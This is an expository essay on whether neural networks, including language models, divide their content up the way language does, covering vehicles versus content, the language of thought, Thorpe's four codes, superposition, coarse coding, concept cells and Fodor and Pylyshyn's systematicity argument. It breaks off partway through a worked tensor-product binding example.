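# Distributed representations and superposition: is neural content divided up the way language is?

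## What would it mean for neural content to be divided up like language?

An artificial neural network turns inputs into outputs by passing numbers through many simple, interconnected processing elements. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are neural networks. A language model's numbers hold information about Paris, French grammar and the tone of the message it has just received, but it is not obvious what form that information takes. In a sentence, information comes in separate pieces. For example, "Paris is north of London" contains a word for Paris, and the same word appears in many other sentences. Philosophers have often supposed that thought is built in a similar way, from concepts instead of words. Neural networks look different, at least at first, because they commonly spread one item over many processing elements and use each element for many items. Since the 1980s, philosophers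 and cognitive scientists have argued about whether such a system can contain anything that works like a word, and researchers who study the inner workings of trained networks now have evidence to add.

### Units, vectors and directions

Each processing element is a unit, and at any moment a unit has an activation, which is a number. Every connection between two units has a numerical weight, which is positive if the connection excites and negative if it inhibits. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the usual rule that one unit's influence on another is its activation times the weight of the connection, and that the influences on a unit add up. An activation function then converts the total into the receiving unit's own activation. With a simple step function whose threshold is 0.65, a total of 0.7 gives an activation of 1 and a total of 0.2 gives 0. Designers usually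 arrange units in layers, each feeding the next. Two fully connected layers of 100 units each already need 10,000 weights, so a training procedure adjusts the weights gradually in response to examples, instead of someone setting them by hand.

An activation vector lists the activations of all the units in a layer at one moment. If a layer has two units, the first with activation 3 and the second with activation 4, its vector is (3, 4). One can draw this on graph paper as a point three steps along and four steps up, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. A layer of a thousand units needs a thousand axes, which nobody can draw, but the arithmetic is the same.

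A direction is a way for such an arrow to point, whatever its length. Some directions run along an axis and so involve a single unit. Most run at a slant. Let $d = (0.6, 0.8)$, a slanted arrow of length 1. To find how far an activation vector $a$ extends along $d$, multiply the matching entries and add the results:

$$a \cdot d = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2$$

This is the dot product. For (3, 4) it is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, the full length of the arrow, because (3, 4) points along $d$. It is 3 for both (5, 0) and (1, 3), although the two patterns differ greatly on both units. For (4, −3) it is 0, even though both units are far from zero.

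The dot product is the same sum as in the rule for influence, so a unit in the next layer with incoming weights of 0.6 and 0.8 receives the value along $d$ as its total input. If this value rises and falls with how likely a text is to be in French, later layers can use that information even though neither of the two units tracks it alone.

But the same vector can be divided up in more than one way. Let $e = (0.8, -0.6)$, a direction at right angles to $d$. The vector $(5, 0)$ is 3 times $d$ plus 4 times $e$, and it is also 5 on the first unit and 0 on the second. Both descriptions are exact, and nothing in the vector itself favours either one.

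### Vehicle and content

A vehicle is the physical or computational item that carries a content, such as a word, a pattern of activation or a direction in activation space. The content is what the representation is about. People who study neural networks often conflate the two. One example is the word "feature", which is common in *interpretability*, the field that tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs. In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher of mind finds that two influential interpretability papers use the word both for properties in the world, such as the colour red, and for things inside the network, such as directions. The word therefore covers both contents and vehicles, although which contents a network represents is a separate research question from which parts of it do the representing.

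Suppose a church stands north of a bridge. The sentence "The church is north of the bridge" and a map with a cross drawn above a pair of parallel lines both represent this fact, which involves two things and a relation between them. The sentence has a separate part for each: "the church", "the bridge" and "is north of". The map has a mark for the church and a mark for the bridge, but no separate mark for the relation, which is represented by the position of the cross relative to the lines. Deleting "is north of" from the sentence leaves the other words in place, but removing the relation from the map requires moving or erasing a mark.

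Camp argues in *Why Maps are Not Propositional* that this reflects a real difference in how the two formats work. Putting a marker on a map always means that something is at that place, whereas a sentence can attach almost any property to almost any subject. Camp grants that an extremely long sentence could capture everything in a map, colour value by colour value, but the two would be equivalent only in the information they carry. People would still build them, change them and draw information from them in different ways.

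So we can't infer the structure of a vehicle from the structure of its content. Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, applied this point to thinking. The contents of human thought can clearly be separated and recombined, but it doesn't follow that anything in the brain can be. Hurley imagined two apparent thinkers. Mycroft, whose brain a Martian philosopher programmed and then abandoned, has sentence-like structures inside and does most of his "thinking" from an armchair. Marlowe has only a neural network without such structures, shaped by a linguistic upbringing and constant dealings with the world. Hurley's intuition was that Marlowe has the better claim to be a real thinker. But the two differ in history as well as internal structure, and the intuition may come from Mycroft's strange origin. Even so, the more modest lesson still holds that one has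 to examine the vehicles themselves to learn how they are structured.

### The language of thought

A language has discrete words, which keep their identity from one sentence to the next, and rules for combining them. The meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined, a property called compositionality. For example, "John" denotes John in both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", and the two sentences differ only in how their words are arranged.

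The language of thought hypothesis extends this picture from speech to thinking. It holds that to believe that whales are mammals is to stand in a psychological relation to a mental sentence, whose parts include mental words for whales and for mammals. William of Ockham worked out a version around 1323, but the modern debate dates from *The Language of Thought* (1975), in which Jerry Fodor argued that the best psychological theories of the time already relied on such a system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Fodor meant this as a claim about vehicles, the mental states that carry content. Nearly everyone agrees that what a person believes, in believing that P and Q, is complex. Fodor added that the mental state itself has parts, so that the state of intending P and Q includes an item of the same type that would be present in intending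 P alone.

In *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, Chalmers separates Fodor's claim that thought has structured representations from his claim that thinking is computation over symbols, and rejects only the second. The distinction matters for neural networks because a network could in principle have structured representations without processing them the way a conventional program processes symbols.

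The most detailed recent account of what makes a format language-like comes from Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, in *The Best Game in Town*, which first appeared online in December 2022. They list six properties:

1. Discrete constituents. One can delete "square" from "That is a pink square object" and leave the other words intact. In a picture of a pink square, the same patch represents both the colour and the shape.
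2. Role-filler independence. "John" is the same constituent whether John does the loving or receives it, and the role of lover is the same whoever fills it.
3. Predicate-argument structure. "John smokes" applies a predicate to an argument, and the result is true or false. A single unit that stood for John's smoking would not qualify, because the vehicle itself has to have the structure.
4. Logical operators, that is, separate symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if".
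5. Inferential promiscuity. The representations are available for inference automatically, without help from a spoken language.
6. Abstract content. A symbol can stand for bottles in general, with no particular shape or colour.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues treat the six properties as partly independent scales rather than a definition, and allow that perhaps none is strictly necessary. They hypothesize that the properties cluster, so that evidence for one raises the probability of the others, and they find the cluster in perception, in infants and animals, and in fast intuitive judgement. A commentary on their article, *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, calls the resulting case rather weak.

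### Two uses of "concept"

If there is a language of thought, its words are natural candidates for concepts. But "concept" has two main uses, which Margolis and Laurence (2007), in *The Ontology of Concepts*, trace to two rival frameworks. In one, a concept is a mental particular, an item in someone's mind that has causes and effects. Shea (2024), in *Concepts at the Interface*, uses the word this way for a component of reasoning that also gives access to stored information. The concept of sport, for example, gives access to memories of games and a sense of what playing them is like. In the other framework, a concept is an abstract object, a constituent of what is thought rather than of anyone's thinking.

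The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes the main exchange between the two sides. Christopher Peacocke objects to the first use that different people may represent the same concept differently, and that there may be concepts no human will ever acquire. Defenders reply that a mental representation, like a word, is a type that can have many instances or none. Whichever side is right, saying that a network "contains separate concepts" is ambiguous, because it could mean either that the network has separable vehicles or that what it represents has separable constituents.

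Some philosophers hold that certain states have non-conceptual content. This can mean content that a state can have even if its bearer lacks the concepts needed to specify it, or content that isn't made up of concepts at all. Heck (2007), in *Are There Different Kinds of Content?*, distinguishes perceptions from beliefs on this basis.

### Five marks of language-like division

Much of the six-property list concerns what a format can express or what a thinker can do with it. Individuation, or what makes something one content distinct from the next, is a narrower question. A system might keep its contents perfectly separate and still have no symbol for "or". Language has five features that bear on individuation, and they overlap only partly with the six properties.

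The items of a language are discrete. No English word lies halfway between "cat" and "dog", and a blend of the two spellings is not a word. A drawing, however, could show an animal halfway between the two. Camp points out that many maps rely on such continuous variation, with lines that follow the bend of a road or shades that deepen with rainfall.

Words can be recombined. Anyone who has the words for "John loves Mary" also has the words for "Mary loves John", and each word means the same thing in both sentences. Recombinability is a matter of degree. In a family tree, any name can go at any node, but two branches meeting at a node always mean common ancestry, so recombining the names only produces statements about ancestry.

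A sentence is also uniquely decomposable. In "The dog barked and the cat fled", for example, the words "the cat fled" form a constituent, whereas "barked and the" has no meaning of its own and so doesn't count as one. Some sentences allow two analyses, but each analysis goes with a different meaning ("old men and women" may or may not include young women). The vector (5, 0), by contrast, splits exactly into parts along the two units or along $d$ and $e$. If activation vectors have a right decomposition, something beyond the arithmetic has to determine which one it is.

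Words are shareable, in that two speakers who each say "chair" produce two instances of one word. Fodor required concepts to be shareable too, because otherwise no two people could hold the same belief. For Peacocke, people may share a content while the vehicles that carry it differ between them, so a test for sharing has to specify whether it compares contents or vehicles.

The last mark is that contents affect behavior separately. Mary walks to the refrigerator because she wants orange juice and believes that there is some inside. She also believes that Abraham Lincoln was president, but she would walk to the refrigerator without that belief. Fodor's slogan was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation", meaning that when a belief causes something, there must be an item that does the causing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's counterexample is a chess program. The designer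 of a rival program said that it "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark helps one predict the program's moves, but nothing in the code corresponds to that sentence. Fodor could reply that the program merely conforms to a rule and never consults it. Even so, the example shows how a system could lack this mark, since the program has no separate item that one could remove to stop the queen from coming out.

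A code can have some of these marks and lack others. The column in a mercury thermometer varies continuously, so its contents are not discrete, yet any two thermometers with the same scale can share a reading. Constituents can also be discrete without being fully recombinable. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues note that "green" might be a separate item in both "green apple" and "green pen" and still change its identity depending on the noun it is paired with. Each mark therefore needs its own evidence in a neural network.

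## How does a distributed code differ from one unit per concept?

The simplest way to represent concepts in a network is to give each one its own unit, so that one unit turns on for chimpanzees and another for onions. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) call this a local representation in *Distributed Representations*, a classic chapter of connectionism, the approach in psychology that models thinking with neural networks. They recommend distributed representations instead, in which many units together represent each item, and each unit helps represent many items.

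A local code has some of the features of language almost automatically. Its items are discrete, for example, and one can remove the unit for onions without changing the unit for chimpanzees. Distributed codes are harder to judge on this point because the definition covers several quite different arrangements.

### Four codes for coloured shapes

In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe compared four ways neurons might encode coloured shapes. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note by an interpretability researcher, reviews these four codes. Every unit is either on or off. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, making sixteen possible objects. The codes differ in what they can represent and in what a later unit can pick out with a linear readout, which is a weighted sum followed by a threshold.

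Thorpe's local code has sixteen units, one for each combination of colour and shape. It can represent several objects at once, since a red circle and a blue square turn on different units. A linear readout can pick out any set of objects. For example, a later unit can detect black circles and white triangles with a weight of 1 from the unit for each, a weight of 0 from the others and a threshold of 0.5. It could detect red objects in the same way, with a weight of 1 from each of the four units for red objects, but Olah doesn't think this code has a feature for red. Researchers often look for a concept in a network by training such a readout, called a linear probe. The example shows that a probe can succeed even when the network has no separate item for the concept.

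The semi-local code has eight units, four for the colours and four for the shapes. A green square turns on the "green" and "square" units, and a green circle turns on the same "green" unit, much as the same word appears in two phrases. But a red circle and a blue square shown together turn on the same four units as a red square and a blue circle. The code doesn't show which colour goes with which shape, which Hinton and colleagues call the binding problem.

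The binding problem affects readouts even when only one object is present. Suppose a later unit should fire for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles. Let $b$, $w$, $c$ and $t$ be its weights from "black", "white", "circle" and "triangle", and let $\theta$ be its threshold. Then we need

$$b + c > \theta, \quad w + t > \theta, \quad b + t \le \theta, \quad w + c \le \theta.$$

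Adding the first two conditions gives $b + w + c + t > 2\theta$, but adding the last two gives $b + w + c + t \le 2\theta$, so no choice of weights can satisfy all four. Hinton and colleagues give a version with letters, in which a unit has to accept "wig" and "leg" but reject "weg" and "lig".

The highly distributed code needs only four units, because four on-off units have $2^4 = 16$ patterns, one per object. If someone assigns the patterns arbitrarily, a green square might be 1011 and a green circle 0100, which have no active unit in common. A single threshold unit can still pick out any one object, with positive weights from the units that should be on and negative weights from the rest. But it can pick out only 1,882 of the 65,536 possible sets of objects, and "all the green ones" would be among them only by luck. The code also has no pattern left over for two objects at once, or for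 something in between, like a purple square with rounded corners.

Thorpe's semi-distributed code uses separate groups of units for colour and shape, but within each group, concepts share units. In Olah's description, units A and B together stand for green, and units D and E together stand for square. If each colour turns on two units in a group of four, the group can represent six colours, one for each possible pair, rather than the four it could represent with one unit per colour. A readout can detect the colour on units 1 and 2 by giving each a weight of 1 and using a threshold of 1.5, since every other pair includes at most one of the two. But this works only if one colour is present at a time, because different combinations of colours can turn on the same units. The colours on units 1 and 2 and on units 3 and 4 would together turn on all four units, and so would the colours on 1 and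 3 and on 2 and 4.

### Composition and superposition

Olah argues that Thorpe's codes differ in two ways, although their names suggest a single scale from local to distributed. The semi-local code uses composition, representing an object by combining independent features. The highly distributed code uses superposition, representing many items with no features in common over a few units. The semi-distributed code uses both.

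A group of $m$ on-off units has $2^m$ patterns, so using some to represent combinations of features leaves fewer for separate items. If $n$ features can each be present or absent in any combination, they need $2^n$ patterns, so $n$ can't be larger than $m$. If only one item is present at a time, the units can represent $2^m$ items. Ten units can therefore represent ten freely combinable features or 1,024 items that never occur together.

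There are intermediate cases, because most combinations of features hardly ever occur. If at most two features are present at once, 44 features have 1 + 44 + 946 = 991 possible combinations, counting the empty one, which fit into the 1,024 patterns of ten binary units. This is why superposition depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at a time. A network would still have to recover the features, which according to Olah takes a non-linear step when items are in full superposition. ("How can a layer hold more features than it has dimensions?" covers the geometry.)

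The number of units doesn't determine which strategy a network uses. Four units could also represent our sixteen objects with two units for colour and two for shape. Readouts for green and for square would then both be possible, and one could change the colour without changing the shape. This assignment uses the same sixteen patterns as the arbitrary one and is equally compact, but only this one gives all objects of the same colour the same pattern on the colour units, and all objects of the same shape the same pattern on the shape units.

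Recurring parts also help a network to generalize. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by strengthening the connections from all the units in the chimpanzee pattern. The gorilla pattern shares many of these units, so the network also predicts that gorillas like onions. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans don't, the corrections weaken the connections from the units all the apes share, and the link to onions remains on the units specific to chimpanzees. When the items are unrelated, the same spillover is harmful and is called interference. Olah therefore thinks it is misleading to credit distributed representations with both good generalization and room for more features than units. The first comes from composition and the second from superposition, and more of one generally means less of the other.

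Olah also describes a sense of "distributed" that he sets aside as trivial. Two features might lie along slanted directions at right angles, like $d$ and $e$ in the two-unit layer described earlier. Both units then take part in both features, but rotating the axes would recover a local code. The case is geometrically trivial, but it matters for the comparison with language because no unit needs to correspond to a concept even when the concepts are perfectly separate.

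### Coarse coding

Unlike the shapes and colours so far, position doesn't come in a fixed list of values. Hinton and colleagues use it to show why units that respond to many things might work better in a network. Suppose a network uses on-off units to represent where a dot lies on a square. A local code divides the square into small, non-overlapping zones and gives each zone a unit. With 100 units this makes a 10 by 10 grid, so a dot moving straight across the square produces ten different codes. In general, accuracy grows only with the square root of the number of units.

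Now give each unit a larger, circular zone, and let the zones overlap. Whenever the dot crosses the edge of a zone, a unit turns on or off and the code changes. The number of changes along a line is therefore twice the number of zones that the line passes through, and it passes through every zone whose centre is within one radius of it. If the square has sides of length 1 and the 100 zones have a radius of 0.2, about 40 centres lie close enough to the line. That gives roughly 80 changes, compared with ten codes from the same number of units in the grid. In a space of $k$ dimensions, with $n$ units and zones of radius $r$, the accuracy $a$ follows

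$$a \propto n\,r^{k-1}.$$

The exponent is $k-1$ because the centres that count lie in a cylinder around the line, whose cross-section has one dimension fewer than the space. Specifying the position and orientation of an edge in three-dimensional space takes six numbers, so doubling the radius makes the combination of active units $2^5 = 32$ times as accurate, even though each unit on its own becomes less precise.

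Hinton and colleagues call this coarse coding. It fails when many dots are present at once, because each zone then contains several of them and different arrangements can produce the same activity. Their rule of thumb is that a zone should be about as wide as the distance between dots. Dots in neighbouring positions also activate nearly the same units, so they tend to have similar effects on later units. This suits spatial tasks, where nearby things usually call for similar responses, but it would be a poor way to encode words, because words like "cat" and "cut" look alike but mean different things.

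Coarse coding can also work for items on a list, if each unit stands for a set of items and the active units' sets have only one item in common. In the spatial case, though, the patterns shift step by step as the dot moves, and any boundary between one "position concept" and the next would be one we drew ourselves. Hinton and colleagues say something similar about concepts in general. In a network with local codes, a new unit must be assigned to a new concept at a particular moment, whereas a distributed pattern can split gradually into two variants as the weights change.

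### Is distributed representation non-symbolic?

The philosopher Tim van Gelder looked for what all these codes have in common. *Local versus Distributed Representations*, a LibreTexts textbook section by the psychologist Michael Dawson, summarizes a 1991 paper in which van Gelder distinguished several uses of "distributed". The word sometimes means only that each item extends over many units, and sometimes means coarse coding. Van Gelder settled on a stronger criterion, superposition. Two contents are superposed if the same resources carry both. He had already called superposition the essence of distribution in *Distributed Representation* (1989), with a single point in the space of representations standing for many contents at once.

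For example, a memory with two input units and one output unit can store two associations in the same two weights. It produces 3 for the input (1, 1) and 1 for the input (1, −1) only if $w_1 + w_2 = 3$ and $w_1 - w_2 = 1$, which gives the weights (2, 1). Each association depends on both weights. If we set the first weight to zero, the outputs become 1 and −1, and both are wrong. Changing the first output to 5 while keeping the second at 1 requires changing both weights, to (3, 2).

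Van Gelder (1990), in *Why distributed representation is inherently non-symbolic*, concluded that a genuinely distributed network can't be a symbol system and can't even implement one, in the way that a computer's circuits implement a program. A symbol system has separate tokens, like the words of Fodor's mental sentences, and it is hard to see where those tokens could be if all the contents occupy all of the same resources. By contrast, Hinton and colleagues had regarded distributed representations as one way of implementing more abstract schemes from psychology, such as semantic networks, although they expected the implementation to add powers of its own.

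The two-weight memory gives van Gelder only partial support. Its weights are the sum of two parts, (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, −0.5). The first part produces 3 for the input (1, 1) and 0 for (1, −1), while the second produces 0 for (1, 1) and 1 for (1, −1). So we can delete one association and leave the other intact by subtracting its part, even though neither part has a weight to itself. Superposing contents on the same weights therefore doesn't by itself rule out separable parts.

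But those parts depend on the two inputs we chose, just as the parts of the vector (5, 0) depended on the choice of directions. The weights (2, 1) are also the solution for a memory that has to produce 2 for (1, 0) and 1 for (0, 1), and in that memory each weight belongs to a single association. One could defend van Gelder by saying that real symbols don't depend on how someone analyses them. The section "Can a distributed pattern have parts that work like words?" covers whether sums of patterns can serve as constituents.

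Van Gelder's definition concerns vehicles, or how contents map onto units and weights. John Haugeland thought that kinds of representation should instead be distinguished by their contents. In *Representational Genera*, he uses "genus" for a broad family of representations. Natural languages and programming languages belong to the logical genus, and pictures, maps and scale models to the iconic one. Roth's *Haugeland on Representational Genera* explains that Haugeland argued that the contents themselves differ between genera, against the usual view that a sentence and a picture can have the same content and differ in how they represent it. The sentence "the Earth is round" picks out an object and a property, while a silhouette of the Earth against a bright background represents only a pattern of light and dark from some point of view. Someone who knows about planets can get from the silhouette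 to the sentence only by adding content that the silhouette lacks.

In his encyclopedia entry *Distributed vs. local representation*, van Gelder allows that definitions based on the mapping between items and resources may be misguided, and he names Haugeland's as an alternative. If Haugeland is right, distributed representation needs more than shared weights to be a genus. It also needs a characteristic kind of content, different from that of sentences and pictures. A commenter on Roth's summary objects that much depends on the word "content", because a picture and a sentence can be about the same planet. Haugeland partly answers this in a footnote, where he explains that he meant the object as the representation presents it, and a silhouette and a sentence present the Earth differently. That makes his claim more plausible but less of a rival to van Gelder's, because a network could store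 sentence-like contents in superposition or picture-like contents one per unit.

Dawson objects instead that none of these definitions separates neural networks from the symbolic models they were supposed to replace. A mental image extends over a large area of cortex, and many psychologists count images as classical representations. Dawson argues that symbolic models also use superposition when they define concepts by sets of features. In a semantic network, a standard symbolic model of memory, "has wings" helps define both "canary" and "robin", so one resource serves several concepts.

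This counts against the loose definition, which requires only that each unit take part in representing many items, but it is less convincing against full superposition. "Has wings" means the same thing for canaries as for robins, and each bird also has features of its own, so the semantic network is closer to Thorpe's semi-local code. In the two-weight memory, by contrast, every weight helps store both associations and has no meaning of its own. But van Gelder accepted that superposition comes in degrees, so a defender of his view still has to explain how much of it makes a system non-symbolic.

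### Two senses of superposition

Interpretability researchers now use "superposition" more narrowly than van Gelder did. In his sense, contents are in superposition if they occupy the same units or weights. In the newer sense, a layer is in superposition if it represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features have to overlap.

The two-weight memory is superposed only in the older sense. It stores two associations in two dimensions, at right angles, and recalls both exactly. Two features along the slanted directions $d$ and $e$ are also superposed only in the older sense. Superposition in the newer sense implies some of the older kind, because if there are more features than units, some unit must be used for more than one feature. But it may imply only a little, since a layer could have a separate unit for every feature except two, which share one.

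So evidence about one doesn't settle the other. If a layer had fewer features than dimensions, it would have no superposition in the newer sense, but it could still spread every feature over every unit, as van Gelder's definition requires. Interference, the error in reading one feature that comes from other active features, results from having more features than dimensions, not from sharing units as such. Showing that a language model represents more features than it has dimensions doesn't establish van Gelder's conclusion about symbols. Separating overlapping features doesn't refute him either, unless the separated features are also shown to function as symbols.

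### Concept cells and mixed selectivity

Some recordings from human brains seem to show that one unit per concept is a realistic option. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported recordings from single neurons in people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes in their brains. One neuron responded to many different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all to pictures of other people. Neurons like this are now called concept cells. They resemble the "grandmother cell", an imaginary neuron that represents only one's grandmother. Neuroscientists had long treated that idea as something of a joke.

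The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2009 that findings like these make local codes biologically plausible. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, replied that a very selective neuron is still compatible with a distributed code. They cite a 2008 analysis by Quian Quiroga and colleagues, which estimated that a familiar item activates about two in every thousand neurons in the medial temporal lobe, the region that includes the hippocampus. This region has around a billion neurons, so about two million would respond to each item. That number is compatible with Bowers's view, since most local theories allow many copies of each dedicated unit. His view is harder to reconcile with the estimate that each neuron may respond to between 50 and 150 different objects.

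Bowers suggested that those 50 to 150 stimuli might all be the same person. Plaut and McClelland reply that people can recognize too many things for this to be true. The analysis behind the estimate put the proportion of distinct stimuli that activate a given neuron at between 0.2 and 1 per cent. If each neuron responded to only one thing, even the lowest figure would imply that people could recognize at most 500 things, and they obviously know more than that. The argument is good but limited, because it extrapolates from the small set of pictures that anyone can show a patient.

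The same limitation affects the evidence for local codes. In one study that Plaut and McClelland discuss, a single neuron out of 850 responded strongly to one face out of 27 and weakly to another. The neuron might also have responded to faces the experimenters didn't show, or it might have responded only to a detail that the other faces in the set happened to lack. Bowers, in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, insists that grandmother cell theory concerns only familiar items, and that nobody ever proposed neurons for novel faces or thoughts. Bowers, Martin and Gale, in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*, make this their main complaint against later critics. This is a fair point about which pictures to use, but experimenters still can't test a neuron on everything the subject knows.

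Plaut and McClelland point out that a code is local only relative to some set of entities. In a well-known model of reading, the word "time" activates four letter units and one word unit. The letter units are a local code for letters and a distributed code for words. Whether a neuron is "local" therefore depends on which things count as single items, and it's not clear what the single item would be for a grandmother, whom people see at many ages and from many angles.

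Much of the dispute is about activity, but Plaut and McClelland suspect that Bowers was really concerned with knowledge, which lies in the connections. If one removes the unit for "time" from the reading model, it no longer treats "time" as a word, however many other units the word activates. This is closer to the question of whether contents operate separately. Recordings alone can't answer that question, but damaging units can, at least in artificial networks. In an experiment described by LibreTexts, Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005) trained a network on a logic problem and then disabled its sixteen hidden units (those between input and output) one at a time. The more local a unit's role was, the more severe and specific the deficit. Nobody had designed those units to be local, so training can evidently produce something close to one unit per function in at least some parts of a network.

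Plaut and McClelland would expect the degree to which a code is distributed to vary with the task. They distinguish between how many neurons respond to an item and how closely related the items that activate a single neuron are. A code can be sparse even if each neuron responds to unrelated items. The rat hippocampus, for example, uses very sparse codes, but the same neuron can respond to quite different places in two similar environments. Networks tend to learn denser patterns, which help them generalize, when similar inputs require similar outputs. When similar inputs require different outputs, as with words and faces, the patterns become sparser, which reduces interference.

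In other brain regions, many neurons don't correspond to any single item or property. A neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to a combination of several factors, and the mixing is non-linear if the response to the combination isn't just the sum of the responses to each factor. Non-linear mixing can make a code easier to read out. In the semi-local code, no set of weights lets a later unit detect both black circles and white triangles but not black triangles or white circles. Adding one unit that comes on only for black circles makes this possible, with a weight of 2 from the new unit, −1 from "black", −1 from "circle" and a threshold of −0.5. The total is then 0 for black circles and white triangles, and −1 for black triangles and white circles.

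Rigotti and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, found many such neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys doing a memory task. The mixed responses let a linear readout group the task conditions in many more ways than a code with one neuron per property could. The number of possible groupings fell on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. A researcher looking for a neuron for each property would have missed this useful variety.

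## Can a distributed pattern have parts that work like words?

In the two-weight memory, we could delete one association by subtracting its pattern and leave the other intact. Words can also be recombined in new sentences, and some philosophers have argued that distributed patterns have no parts that can be recombined this way.

### The argument from systematicity

The best-known argument comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They observe that abilities to speak and think come in groups. A native English speaker who knows how to say that John loves the girl also knows how to say that the girl loves John. Someone who learned English from a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

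Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property systematicity. It concerns grammar rather than vocabulary, since one can easily know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer". They think it holds for thought as well as speech, and for animals as well as people. For example, they would bet against finding many animals that can learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle but can't learn to pick the one where the triangle is larger. (Gareth Evans's Generality Constraint is a related requirement, which "Does distributed coding make neural states non-conceptual?" covers.)

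The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and this is not an accident.
2. To have a thought is to be in a certain representational state, so the ability to be in one of these states must be connected with the ability to be in the other.
3. If both representations consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and each part means about the same in both, this connection is what we would expect.
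4. If the representations don't share parts, the connection is a mystery. A network could have a node for one thought and simply lack a node for the other.
5. So mental representations have recurring constituents, as sentences do.

Fodor and Pylyshyn deny that distributing a representation over many units gives it constituents, because a representation has constituents only if its parts are meaningful. A pattern over fifty units has fifty parts, but if none of them represents anything, the pattern is as atomic as a single unit. Meaningful features aren't enough either. Suppose a network represents John's loving the girl with the features "John-as-agent", "loves" and "the-girl-as-patient". If these features are atomic, "John-as-agent" has no more in common with "John-as-patient" than with "has-a-handle", so a network could have "John-as-agent" without "John-as-patient".

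*Systematicity redux* sets out the resulting dilemma. A network that can't explain systematicity isn't an adequate theory of how the mind is organised, but one that explains it by implementing a language of thought isn't an alternative to the language of thought.

Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, objects that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument proves too much. They begin with a network that has one unit per thought and then extend their conclusion to all distributed networks. But everyone agrees that a network can implement a Turing machine, which can process sentences with constituents, and their argument would rule this out too. Chalmers compares them to a scientist who proves that life can't arise on any planet and, when reminded of Earth, says she meant any other planet.

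One could reply that the argument concerns any system whose representations lack sentence-like constituents, so networks that implement a symbol system are exempt. Chalmers thinks this version assumes what it needs to prove. It fits the five steps better, but it depends heavily on step 4, the claim that only shared, sentence-like parts could explain systematicity, so one working alternative would defeat it.

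Chalmers attributes the local network's failure to the binding problem, which arises because each concept is tied to one place. By contrast, the symbol for John can appear in any square of a Turing machine's tape. Chalmers argues that distributed representations can also have this flexibility, because the pattern for a concept can change with the concept's role.

### Coffee in context

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky developed two replies to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Both build on his view in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) that the numbers in a network correspond to features finer-grained than the concepts people consciously use.

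In his first reply, Smolensky looked for the representation of coffee by subtraction. Suppose a network represents a cup of coffee with features such as "upright container", "porcelain surface", "finger-sized handle", "hot liquid", "burnt smell" and "brown liquid touching porcelain". An empty cup has only the first three. Subtracting the pattern for the empty cup leaves hot liquid, a burnt smell and brown liquid touching porcelain, which together represent coffee as found in a cup. Subtracting an empty can from a can of coffee leaves a different pattern, which includes dry granules and no hot liquid. The representation of coffee is thus a family of overlapping patterns, and no single pattern appears in every context.

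Smolensky counted these patterns as constituents, though context-dependent ones. The example shows that a distributed pattern can have meaningful parts, which Fodor and Pylyshyn had not found in networks. But it doesn't yet explain systematicity, for which they require a shared part to make about the same contribution to meaning wherever it occurs. If John-as-lover merely resembles John-as-beloved, a network might still have learned only one of them. Fodor and Pylyshyn would compare extreme context dependence to an idiom, since understanding "bucket" hardly helps with "the man kicked the bucket".

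Recent evidence suggests that some parts vary less with context than the pattern for "coffee" does. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) gave a vision network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both. The sum of the activation vectors for the first two pictures was close to the vector for the third. Ten further examples showed the same effect in the network's activations but not in the pictures' pixels. They also found that subtracting the vector for "ball" from the vector for "pink ball" gives a direction for pink, and that adding this direction to the vector for "elephant" gives something close to the vector for "pink elephant".

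But addition alone can't show what is pink. If $f$ gives the vector for a scene and all these sums were exact, then

$$f(\text{elephant}) + f(\text{pink ball}) = f(\text{elephant}) + f(\text{pink}) + f(\text{ball}) = f(\text{pink elephant}) + f(\text{ball}).$$

If a vector were exactly the sum of its features, an elephant with a pink ball would have the same vector as a pink elephant with an ordinary ball. Real vectors are only approximately such sums, so the difference might lie in what the sums leave out. Either way, a network that has to keep track of who loves whom needs something more than addition.

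### Binding by multiplication

Smolensky supplies the missing operation in his second reply, and Guarini (1996) explains it in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*. Each item, or filler, has a vector, and so does each role that an item can play. We put a filler in a role by multiplying every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector. The result is their tensor product, written $\otimes$. If the filler's vector has $n$ entries and the role's has $m$, the product has $n \times m$ entries, which we can arrange in a grid. We represent a whole sentence by adding the grids.

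A small example has two people and two roles. Let

$$\text{John} = \text{subject} = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1), \qquad \text{Mary} = \text{object} = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, -1).$$

Using the same vectors for people and roles keeps the numbers simple and causes no confusion, because fillers supply the rows of the grid and roles supply the columns. For "John loves Mary", we need John in the subject role and Mary in the object role:

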